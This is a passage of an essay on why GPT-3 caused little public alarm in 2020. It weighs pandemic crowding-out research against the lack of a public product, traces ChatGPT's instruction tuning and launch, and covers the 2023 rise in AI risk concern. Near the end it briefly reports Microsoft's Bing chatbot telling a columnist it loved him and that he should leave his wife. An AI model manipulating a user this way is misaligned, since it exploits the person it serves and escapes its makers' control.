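Attention can also affect worry. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and colleagues found in experiments that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports that a risk also seemed less dangerous when people were not paying attention to it. If this applies to AI, the pandemic could have reduced fear of GPT-3 by keeping people from thinking about it, even if their capacity for worry has no limit.

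### How much of the news COVID-19 took up

*Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Krawczyk, Chelkowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest count of pandemic coverage. It covers front-page articles from 172 major news sites in 11 countries. From January to 15 October 2020, 25.3% of about 4.5 million articles had a word such as "covid", "lockdown" or "quarantine" in the headline or short description. The share was between 20% and 30% in every country. False matches were rare, as the same search matched only 0.03% of articles from 2015 to 2019.

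The share was higher in Croatia. *Infoveillance of the Croatian Online Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Beliga, Martinčić-Ipšić and colleagues, 2021) covers everything that eight news sites published from January 2020 to mid-January 2021. On average, about 57% of a site's articles were related to COVID-19. But the researchers also searched the body of each article, and their keywords included officials such as the health minister, so a story about a cancelled concert could count. The average also gives a small site as much weight as a large one, and about 45% of all 270,359 articles were related to COVID-19.

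The Croatian data also cover the weeks when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and opened the API. From 23 May to 14 June 2020, Croatia was between waves of infection and new cases fell to zero. But 43% of articles were still about the pandemic, so the lull did not free much room for other news.

Nothing else that Krawczyk and colleagues counted on these front pages appeared nearly as often as COVID-19. Donald Trump appeared in an average of 2.5% of articles across the 11 countries, and Joe Biden in 0.45%. These figures must be higher for American sites alone, and they exclude election stories that named neither man in the headline or description, as well as most coverage of the Floyd protests.

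The pandemic probably kept GPT-3 off some front pages and evening newscasts, where people come across subjects they weren't looking for. But a lack of news space was probably not the main reason GPT-3 caused little public concern. Hundreds of outlets had covered it by late August, and many of those articles would have run in technology sections, where editors still needed technology stories.

### What happened to attention to climate change

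Attention to climate change on Twitter in the UK fell steeply in early 2020. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

The drop was larger on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues used data on every link that people in the United States shared there in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022). Links about climate change or global warming typically made up 0.25% of the daily total until late March 2020, and 0.05% from then until early August. The number of climate links also fell, so their share did not shrink simply because people shared more links about other things.

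Some of this fall may have happened because there were fewer events to post about, rather than because people had less attention to spare. In the year before the pandemic there were school strikes, protests by the campaign group Extinction Rebellion and huge wildfires in Australia. Lockdowns then made marches difficult.

People began sharing more climate links again in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires in the United States, with the largest increase in the West, near the fires. Evidently, people could still turn to another subject during the pandemic when something dramatic happened, especially close to home.

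### What happened to worry

People in the United Kingdom kept worrying about climate change during the pandemic, though they posted about it less. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

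The survey followed the same people, so a difference between two samples cannot explain the result. But it measured their concern only once before the pandemic and once during it. Concern might have risen after the protests and wildfires of 2019 and then fallen back in the spring, and the survey would have missed both changes.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much attention they paid to various threats and how worried they were about each. They also measured attention on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention may be finite, but that there is limited evidence that worry is. In a poster, Sisco (2020) reported that attention to terrorism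 also fell, which suggests that the effect is not limited to climate change.

An experiment from April 2020 gives the idea of limited worry a little more support. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly gave 3,203 American internet users a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them saw the same list of research that the government might fund, including three kinds of climate research. People who had just answered questions about climate change supported an average of 1.0 of the three, compared with 0.61 among those asked about the coronavirus. But the experiment measured support for spending rather than worry, and people may reasonably think spending is limited. Those who supported more research on one threat also tended to support more on the other.

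The clearest sign of reduced worry comes from China. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) surveyed residents of Nanjing in 2018–2019 and 2022 for *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, and found that residents considered air pollution significantly less dangerous in 2022. The air had become cleaner, but people's estimated exposure to pollution did not predict how dangerous they thought it was. Posts about air pollution on Weibo, a Chinese social network, also declined in 2020 and 2021, while the number of posts about COVID-19 stayed high.

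This study is weaker evidence than the British one. It surveyed different people in each period, face to face the first time and online the second, and three years is long enough for opinions to change for other reasons. Liu and colleagues caution against reading the difference as strict cause and effect. They also point to the World Risk Poll, a survey of more than 100 countries, in which the share of people naming pollution as the greatest threat in their daily lives fell from 0.62% in 2019 to 0.38% in 2021. But people could name only one threat, so someone who switched from pollution to disease may have been just as worried about pollution as before.

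Together, these studies make it plausible that many people who would have noticed GPT-3 in a normal year missed it in 2020. They give much less reason to think that people heard of it, understood it and were too worried about the virus to care.

### How far the arithmetic goes

A simple calculation shows how much coverage GPT-3 could have lost to the pandemic. Suppose that COVID-19 took up a share *s* of the news, and that without it editors would have divided that space among all other subjects in proportion to each subject's existing coverage. Every other subject would then have received 1/(1 − *s*) times as much coverage. If *s* is 25.3%, that is 1.34 times as much, or about a third more. If *s* is 57%, it is about 2.3 times as much.

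The table sets these results beside the measured falls in attention to climate change, and beside the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Other news without COVID-19, at the 172 sites' share of 25.3% | 1.3 |
| Other news without COVID-19, at the pooled Croatian share of 45% | 1.8 |
| Other news without COVID-19, at the average Croatian share of 57% | 2.3 |
| Fall in the share of UK tweets mentioning climate | 2.3 |
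| Fall in the share of US Facebook links about climate change | 5 |
| Rise in US searches for OpenAI after ChatGPT's release | 15 |
| Daily tweets about ChatGPT compared with GPT-3 | 65 |

COVID-19 would have had to take up 93% of the news for redistribution alone to produce a fifteenfold difference, and more than 98% to produce a 65-fold difference. No count of its share of the news is close to either figure.

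The close match between the British tweets and the Croatian news is a coincidence. Only about 1.5% of British tweets contained the word "covid" in the period when tweets about climate fell by more than half. Many more must have been about the pandemic without using that word, but if people had cut back on every other subject equally, the pandemic would have had to fill 56% of all tweets to explain the fall. More likely, tweets about climate change fell more than tweets about football or pets, perhaps because the people who post about one serious public problem also post about the next.

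GPT-3 could also have lost more attention than an average subject, so the Facebook figure serves as a generous estimate of the pandemic's effect. If the pandemic cut attention to GPT-3 to a fifth of what it would have been, GPT-3 would otherwise have drawn about 1,150 tweets a day instead of 230. That is slightly more than the image generator Midjourney drew in 2022, and less than a tenth of what ChatGPT drew.

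The pandemic of 2020 doesn't explain well why so few Americans were still looking up OpenAI in 2022. By then, GPT-3 had been out for two years and lockdowns had ended in most Western countries. The fifteenfold gap in searches compares the months after ChatGPT's release with the period just before it, so shrinking it to threefold by applying the same factor of five would overstate the pandemic's importance.

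A reasonable guess from these figures is that the pandemic reduced attention to GPT-3 by between a quarter and four fifths. Even a four-fifths reduction would leave most of the gap in tweets unexplained.

### Why the arithmetic could be wrong

The calculation compares shares of front-page articles, shares of readers' time, and numbers of searches and tweets, which don't convert directly into one another. One front-page story might lead a million people to search for a subject, while ten stories in the technology section might lead hardly anyone to. If the pandemic kept GPT-3 off the front page in particular, a count of all articles would understate how much attention GPT-3 lost.

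A story may also have to pass a threshold before it spreads by itself. Suppose that everyone who hears about GPT-3 tells an average of 1.2 other people. The story will keep spreading until few people are left to tell. If the pandemic takes up a quarter of everyone's attention, so that each person tells only 0.9 others, a story that starts with 100 people will reach about 1,000 in total and die out. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest loss of attention could have a very large effect.

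This possibility is hard to rule out, and it is the best reason not to dismiss the pandemic as a cause. But the viral demonstrations in July and the Guardian's essay in September gave GPT-3 good chances to cross such a threshold. Many people with no connection to technology could have shared the story, yet the number of people tweeting about AI each week stayed about level.

The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction, because the pandemic pushed more of daily life online. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) found that, in countries surveyed in both years, the share of people who had used the internet in the past month rose from 54% in 2019 to 63% in 2021. Total attention to things on the internet may have grown, which would have helped a story told mostly through tweets and screenshots. Bored programmers working from home may even have given GPT-3 more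 attention than they would have in an ordinary July.

The studies of worry are also limited because they looked at dangers people already knew about. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. A new worry could be much easier to displace. Someone who has thought about climate change for 20 years is unlikely to drop the subject because of a lockdown, but someone who read a single article about machine-written propaganda might soon forget it. The Nanjing results complicate this idea, because air pollution was a long-standing and visible problem there, and people still came to see it as less dangerous.

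Many people were already uneasy about AI before 2020. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 47% of North Americans said that AI would mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, as did 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 11% in East Asia, according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020). In 2021, 13% of people in East Asia and 28% worldwide expected mostly harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. Only East Asia has figures here for both years, and its two-point rise means little because the surveys covered different sets of countries. Still, these figures give no sign that the pandemic reduced existing worry about AI.

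### GPT-2, before the pandemic

If the pandemic was the main reason GPT-3 caused little alarm, a similar announcement in a quieter year should have caused more. On 14 February 2019, almost a year before most people had heard of the coronavirus, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and refused to release the full model because of the risk of malicious use.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was more frightening than anything it later said about GPT-3. Journalists who tried GPT-2 were impressed by its fluent prose. The researcher Jeremy Howard warned that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible text that would drown out everything else. Other specialists thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm the company described. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months, then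 the full model on 5 November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The episode was well known among people who followed AI, but it caused no mass alarm. GPT-2 has drawn less than a tenth as many tweets a day as GPT-3. The decline in reporting on AI also began before the pandemic.

GPT-2 is an imperfect comparison because it wrote much worse than GPT-3 and its longer passages soon drifted off topic, so there was less to be alarmed about. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may also have made people more sceptical about GPT-3, as Pesenti's mockery of the company suggests. But GPT-2 does show that a company could announce a language model with a warning, in a year without a pandemic, and still not worry most of the public.

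### Two AI stories that broke through in 2020

Stories about algorithms could still make the news during the pandemic. The best example is from England, where the government had cancelled school exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, set grades with a statistical model that used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and some pupils had lost their university places. Teenagers marched on the Department for Education, chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government let pupils have their teachers' grades if those were higher, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

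Facial recognition was in the news that June. Researchers had shown that some systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and after Floyd's death companies came under pressure to stop selling them to the police. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. On 11 June, the day OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

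These cases rule out the simplest crowding-out explanation, that people had no attention left for the dangers of computers. Both stories also got more attention because they were connected to larger ones. England needed the grading model only because of the pandemic, and facial recognition was part of an argument about racism and policing that was already front-page news. They resemble the recession in Zhu's study, which gained attention from news about the war. GPT-3 had no such connection, so a reporter covering hospitals or protests had no reason to mention it.

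Another important difference was that the grading model had hurt a large number of identifiable people, who could describe what had happened to them and knew whom to blame. Facial recognition threatened people with wrongful arrest. The harms that journalists associated with GPT-3 in 2020 were mostly ones it might cause later. Even without a pandemic, it is hard to imagine teenagers marching in the streets over GPT-3's writing.

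### As news of the pandemic declined

If COVID-19 had been holding back interest in AI, that interest should have risen as the pandemic took up less attention. Attention to the pandemic did not decline steadily or everywhere. In the United Kingdom, the number of tweets about COVID-19 was relatively low in 2021 but rose again that November with the Omicron variant, according to *Emotions and Topics Expressed on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Liu and colleagues found that Weibo posts about COVID-19 in Nanjing did not peak until the end of 2022. But people in Europe and North America could give considerably more attention to other subjects by the middle of 2022 than in the spring of 2020.

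Searches for AI and the use of AI hashtags stayed about level until ChatGPT came out, and Americans' concern about AI hardly changed between 2021 and late 2022. There was plenty of AI news in the meantime. The San Francisco Chronicle published its story about Project December in July 2021, OpenAI ended its waiting list that November, and several image generators came out in 2022.

Supporters of the pandemic explanation can fairly reply that a story editors passed over in July 2020 would not have reached the front page a year later merely because there was space. Eisensee and Strömberg found that television usually covered a disaster in the first few days or not at all, and that the chance of a first report fell quickly until about 20 days after the disaster. Other news also took the pandemic's place, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

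That reply explains why people did not return to the 2020 launch later, but not why fresh AI news after it also failed to change the overall level of interest. ChatGPT came out during a war in Europe and the men's football World Cup, and interest in AI rose anyway. Other news can delay or reduce the response to a new technology, but a sufficiently interesting one seems able to overcome much of that competition.

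### Has anyone tested this on GPT-3?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the pandemic reduced attention to GPT-3 or concern about it. The studies of crowding out deal with climate change, air pollution, terrorism and natural disasters, so applying their findings to a language model requires some guesswork.

Researchers could test for crowding out directly by adapting Eisensee and Strömberg's method. They would measure how much room the biggest stories took up on each day from July to September 2020, then check whether GPT-3 got less coverage and fewer searches on the busiest days. Comparing countries would be less informative. COVID-19 took up between 20% and 30% of front-page news in all 11 countries that Krawczyk and colleagues studied. If other stories shared the remaining space in the same proportions everywhere, GPT-3 would get only about 14% more coverage in the country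 with the least COVID-19 news than in the one with the most. Differences in language and in the size of each country's technology industry could easily hide an effect that small.

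## Whether it lacked a product the public could use

The other explanation is that people outside technology had no easy way to try GPT-3. OpenAI came close to testing this on 30 November 2022, when it let anyone use ChatGPT for free on the web. Its developers said the model behind it was hardly new. If they were right, most of the sudden attention must have come from something other than a jump in ability.

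### ChatGPT's first weeks

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that more than a million people used ChatGPT within five days, a number that Facebook took ten months to reach. On the first day, Amjad Masad, who had made one of the GPT-3 demonstrations of 2020, asked it to debug his code. The food blogger Gina Homolka got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, a Stanford dermatologist asked it medical questions, and many students had it do their homework. In 2020, by contrast, most of the people posting GPT-3's output worked in technology.

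*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its release. The investment bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users for January 2023. Willison, in a blog post of the same title about Roose's column, trusted the lower figure more because the higher one came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million is hundreds of times the number of developers using the API in early 2021. A Pew poll found that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023.

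### What its makers said

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people behind ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said "the same basic models" had been in the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus, another researcher, said the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

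This is good evidence, since all three knew the models well and companies rarely play down a hit product. But benchmarks mostly measure whether a model gets the right answer, and a chatbot can become much more pleasant to use without getting more answers right. The versions in the API also differed from ChatGPT in their final training. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI had trained the earlier version to imitate good answers, and did not release one trained with a fuller method until about when ChatGPT came out. Developers in the spring of 2022 therefore had a model close to ChatGPT but not quite as good at working out what they wanted.

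### What had changed since 2020

ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in at least six ways that an ordinary user would notice.

- Instruction tuning, which is further training to make a model follow requests, meant that a plain question usually got an answer. Users no longer had to write a prompt that GPT-3 would continue in the right way.
- OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on conversations. People wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model. Fedus said the conversational data had "a big positive impact".
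- The chat page kept track of the conversation. If an answer was too long or missed the point, the user could say so in the next message instead of rewriting the prompt.
- It was free. OpenAI charged API customers for the text they used, which discourages people from asking silly questions just to see what happens.
- Users needed only an account. OpenAI had dropped the API's waiting list a year earlier, but the API was still a service for developers, and few other people had any reason to sign up.
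- Anyone who saw a surprising answer on Twitter could try the same prompt. Schulman remembered his feed filling up with screenshots. In 2020, most people who saw a GPT-3 screenshot could only trust whoever had posted it.

Some of these changes came well before November 2022, which helps to separate their effects. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that developers had been able to test instruction-tuned models since January 2021. These models became the API's default on 27 January 2022. From then on, a person in a supported country could sign up, open the Playground and type a plain request. Yet searches for AI stayed level until about December, so open sign-up and a model that followed instructions better were not enough by themselves to raise public interest.

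One reason is that hardly anyone knew they could use GPT-3. A week after ChatGPT's release, Winters (2022) wrote in *The Playground is Open* that OpenAI had just made its Playground and chat functions "available to the general public". The Playground had been open without a waiting list for more than a year. Winters was a lawyer at EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and wrote about AI for a living. If the Playground looked new to him, most people had probably never heard of it.

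### The moon landing, explained twice

OpenAI illustrated instruction tuning with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences (both responses are reproduced in teaching slides from Linköping University, 2024). GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The instruction-tuned model produced an explanation: people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth so that everyone could see them.

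GPT-3's answer is a sensible continuation, because a web page containing one such request may well be a list of them. As Leike told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022), predicting the next word is very different from doing what a user wants. An experienced user could have got an explanation by writing its opening words, perhaps as a parent talking to a child, and letting GPT-3 continue. A newcomer who got four more questions would probably have concluded that it was broken.

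Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made the tuned models, which it called InstructGPT. It hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. They ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer.
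3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and the training adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

The contractors had to write many of the earliest prompts themselves, because people seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. Its users had presumably learned that such instructions did not work well.

The researchers then had contractors compare the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 had, to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion.

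On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

The comparison may favor InstructGPT, because many of the prompts came from people who were using an early version of it and so knew they could give it instructions. But OpenAI reports that the contractors also preferred it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had taken no part in the training preferred it about as often as those who had. Customers mostly agreed, although some found it much less creative than the untuned model, according to *OpenAI's alignment plans*.

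ChatGPT's training went further than InstructGPT's. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) showed both models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him in 2015. OpenAI chose this example, and admitted that ChatGPT still gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. But someone trying a chatbot for the first time would probably notice the difference.

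### Was the model of 2020 good enough?

A rival view is that GPT-3 lacked a popular product because it was not good enough for one. The makers' remarks about "the same basic models" do not refute this, because they refer to 2022. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on the 57-subject exam in 2020. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives GPT-3.5's score on the same exam as 70%. ChatGPT could therefore answer considerably more questions correctly than the GPT-3 that people saw in 2020, and it was also easier to use.

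Kantrowitz (2022), in *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Might Be the First Good Chatbot*, called ChatGPT the first chatbot enjoyable enough to talk to and useful enough to ask for information. Companies had been promising good chatbots for years, and people who had tried them had little reason to try another unless it was clearly better.

But much of what made ChatGPT usable did not require a more knowledgeable model. InstructGPT's tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The preference for the tiny InstructGPT over GPT-3 supports this, since it is unlikely to have known more than a model over 100 times its size.

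OpenAI also had the method early. Its researchers had used human feedback to train language models to summarise text by 2020, and customers were testing the first instruction-tuned models seven months after the API opened. If OpenAI had prioritised a public chatbot, it could plausibly have released a passable one during 2021. The model's quality therefore explains the lack of a popular chatbot well for the summer of 2020, less well for 2021, and poorly for most of 2022.

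### Why did nobody else build it?

Altman has suggested that other companies could have built the product first. In January 2023 Connie Loizos, who runs a media company covering venture capital, asked him on stage why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. He said he didn't know, since the model had been in the API for about ten months and he had long believed that people would want to use such models through dialogue. He said OpenAI "kept trying to get people to build it", but nobody quite did, so the company built it itself. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, records these remarks. One reply to the post objects that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots.

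The objection is largely right. OpenAI's guidance had ruled out open-ended chatbots, and when Jason Rohrer built one anyway, the company cut off his access. Altman was talking about 2022, when the strictest wording had probably gone, but developers still needed OpenAI's approval until 36 days before ChatGPT came out. A company deciding in the spring of 2022 whether to spend months on a general chatbot had good reason to fear a refusal. Altman may well have encouraged people in private, but OpenAI's published rules had discouraged them.

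Cost was also a problem for developers. Altman said that an average ChatGPT conversation cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. At five cents each, five million conversations would cost $250,000 a day. An outside developer would have faced Rohrer's choice between charging users and losing money. OpenAI could afford the loss because Microsoft backed it. Documents that Kahn saw projected a net loss of about $545 million for 2022, on revenue of less than $30 million.

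Ouyang and colleagues sorted API customers' prompts by purpose and found that 8.4% were chat, while 45.6% asked the model to write something. ChatGPT could do both, so the demand for a general assistant was probably much larger than the demand for conversation alone. A developer who thought of a chatbot mainly as a companion or a customer service tool could easily have missed that larger demand.

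### How OpenAI nearly shelved it

OpenAI did not see the demand clearly either. A team began building the chatbot in early 2022, partly because conversation seemed a convenient way to collect feedback for training. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers did not embrace it as the company had hoped because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make specialised bots for professionals, but lacked the right data.

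That autumn OpenAI shelved the general chatbot to concentrate on specialised ones, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025). "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes. OpenAI changed its mind in November, after the specialised bots had failed to catch on even inside the company. Brockman described the release as almost a desperate last attempt and said he had doubted it would work.

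Roose's sources emphasised competition. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and planned to launch it with chatbots in early 2023. Some executives worried that a rival would release one first. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, from 2026, names the rival as Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, and reports that Altman ordered the rush after hearing that it was working on a chatbot. These accounts are reasonably consistent, since a company that has shelved a chatbot and is worried about a competitor has two reasons to release it.

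If OpenAI had shelved the chatbot, the public would probably have got a similar one within months, from OpenAI or someone else. But the episode makes it hard to argue that OpenAI knew what effect a public product would have and held it back.

Staff had reasons to expect little interest. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and in November it took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Some employees thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model would seem boring. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that people who worked on the models every day forgot how surprising they could be to everyone else. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Even a tenth of the users would have been 100,000 people in five days, more than the number of developers using the API in early 2021.

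The lukewarm testers are evidence against the simplest product explanation, that people only needed a chat box. The testers had one, with a model much like the one the public got, and some of them did not know what to do with it. Fedus and Schulman, however, both remembered the testers' reactions as encouraging. If Brockman's account is right, part of what the public release added was other users' ideas. Someone who couldn't think of anything to ask could copy an idea from a screenshot, and with a million users a few were bound to find something funny or useful. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Leike said the team did not understand what had made ChatGPT spread.

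### Other systems the public could or could not try

GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT differed in access, ability and the amount of pandemic news at launch, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference mattered most. Several systems from 2022 had some of ChatGPT's advantages but not others, so including them in the comparison helps. The levels of pandemic news in the table are rough judgements.

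| System | Could the public use it? | Ability | Pandemic news | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Only through a few apps | Fluent, but needed careful prompts | High | Excitement among technologists |
| Open API, early 2022 | Yes, by signing up to a paid service for developers | Followed instructions, close to ChatGPT | Medium | No rise in general interest in AI |
| Minecraft character, May 2022 | No | Chatted and carried out requests in a game | Lower | Little notice |
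| LaMDA, June 2022 | No | Fluent conversation | Lower | Worldwide headlines, no lasting rise in interest |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | By invitation, then openly from September | Made convincing pictures from descriptions | Lower | A hit with consumers |
| BlenderBot, 2022 | Yes, in the United States | Weaker conversation | Lower | Flopped |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes, free | Followed instructions and held conversations | Lower | A million users in five days |

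Microsoft showed the Minecraft character at Build, its conference for developers, where its chief technology officer spoke on 25 May, according to Microsoft's *Kevin Scott* (2022). The character ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. Players could talk to it in ordinary English, and when they asked it to do something, Codex wrote the code that made the game do it. The developers achieved this just by putting examples of conversation and code in the prompt. The demonstration was impressive, but the audience could only watch, and most people were not following a conference for programmers.

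In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's conversational model, LaMDA, told The Washington Post that he believed it was sentient. He also published conversations in which it described its feelings. Google said the evidence did not support his claim and later dismissed him. The episode shows that a language model could make headlines around the world without a public product if someone said something startling enough about it. But readers couldn't talk to LaMDA to judge the claim for themselves, or keep using it after the argument died down. Google was still offering LaMDA only in a limited test when ChatGPT came out, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, and its sister company DeepMind had decided against releasing its own chatbot, Sparrow.

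DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, became popular although many people had to wait for an invitation. Even people without access could enjoy the results, because anyone can see at a glance whether a picture matches its description. Critics worried about what pornographers and propagandists would do with it, and OpenAI blocked prompts related to graphic violence and nudity. Midjourney, a rival image generator, drew about four times as many tweets a day as GPT-3. This suggests that a product people could see and use gained considerable attention, though much less than ChatGPT.

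Anthropic's early chatbot, first trained in early 2022 according to Daily Sabah, looks like an even closer comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong transcript called it extremely similar to ChatGPT but said it had generated hardly any buzz, and credited ChatGPT's hype to OpenAI's decision to give everyone access at its own expense. The commenter is probably right that free access was important. But Anthropic had deliberately avoided publicity, so its bot would have stayed obscure however good it was. GPT-3 had plenty of publicity and still reached a much smaller audience than ChatGPT.

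The open API of early 2022 is the most useful comparison, because its models were very close to ChatGPT's, yet general interest in AI did not rise. ChatGPT mainly added conversation, a free web page meant for everyone, and a launch that gave people a reason to look. BlenderBot was a public chatbot and still failed, so the product had to be good as well as available.

A free chatbot based on the GPT-3 of 2020 would very likely have drawn several times the attention that GPT-3 got, but less than ChatGPT did. Joshua Barbeau's ten-hour conversation on Project December shows how absorbing the old model could be for some users. But many people would have asked it for facts or help with work, received confident nonsense and stopped using it.

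## Whether wide use of ChatGPT produced concern about AI risk

By the summer of 2023, many more Americans were worried about AI than before ChatGPT came out. Most Americans had not tried the chatbot by then, though using it may have frightened some of those who had. In the same months, they could also read about a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved, and about scientists and executives who warned that AI might destroy humanity.

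### The warnings of 2023

Microsoft began letting people test its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours. It wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon capped the length of conversations. GPT-3's mistakes in 2020 had mostly been funny, but now the press could report on a chatbot that seemed out of its makers' control. Bing's chatbot had a waiting list, so most people only read about it.

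OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. The letter turned a vague fear into a specific demand that pollsters could ask the public about.

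On 3 April, less than two weeks after the letter, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in total. Earlier questions in the poll may have primed people to worry. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether they supported a pause, in a question that quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity".

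After criticism on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April. It asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, asked about a pause only afterwards, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% chose that answer, and 46% were again concerned. Support for a pause was 57% when the question included no arguments and 60% when it included arguments for both sides. The order and wording of the questions evidently had not caused the first poll's results.

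But people readily worry about a danger that a pollster has just named. In the second poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic and 25% about an alien invasion. Earlier in the poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov had asked about human extinction in general, and only 43% were concerned. That is lower than the figure for AI alone, which is inconsistent because anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should also be concerned about extinction in general. Someone could also call extinction a concern because it would be so terrible, even if they thought it extremely unlikely.

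On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make systems like GPT-4 possible, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. In 2020 the press had mostly treated fear of such machines as a joke or an exaggeration, but it was harder to dismiss when it came from Hinton, who was not selling a chatbot.

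On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of which sold AI products.

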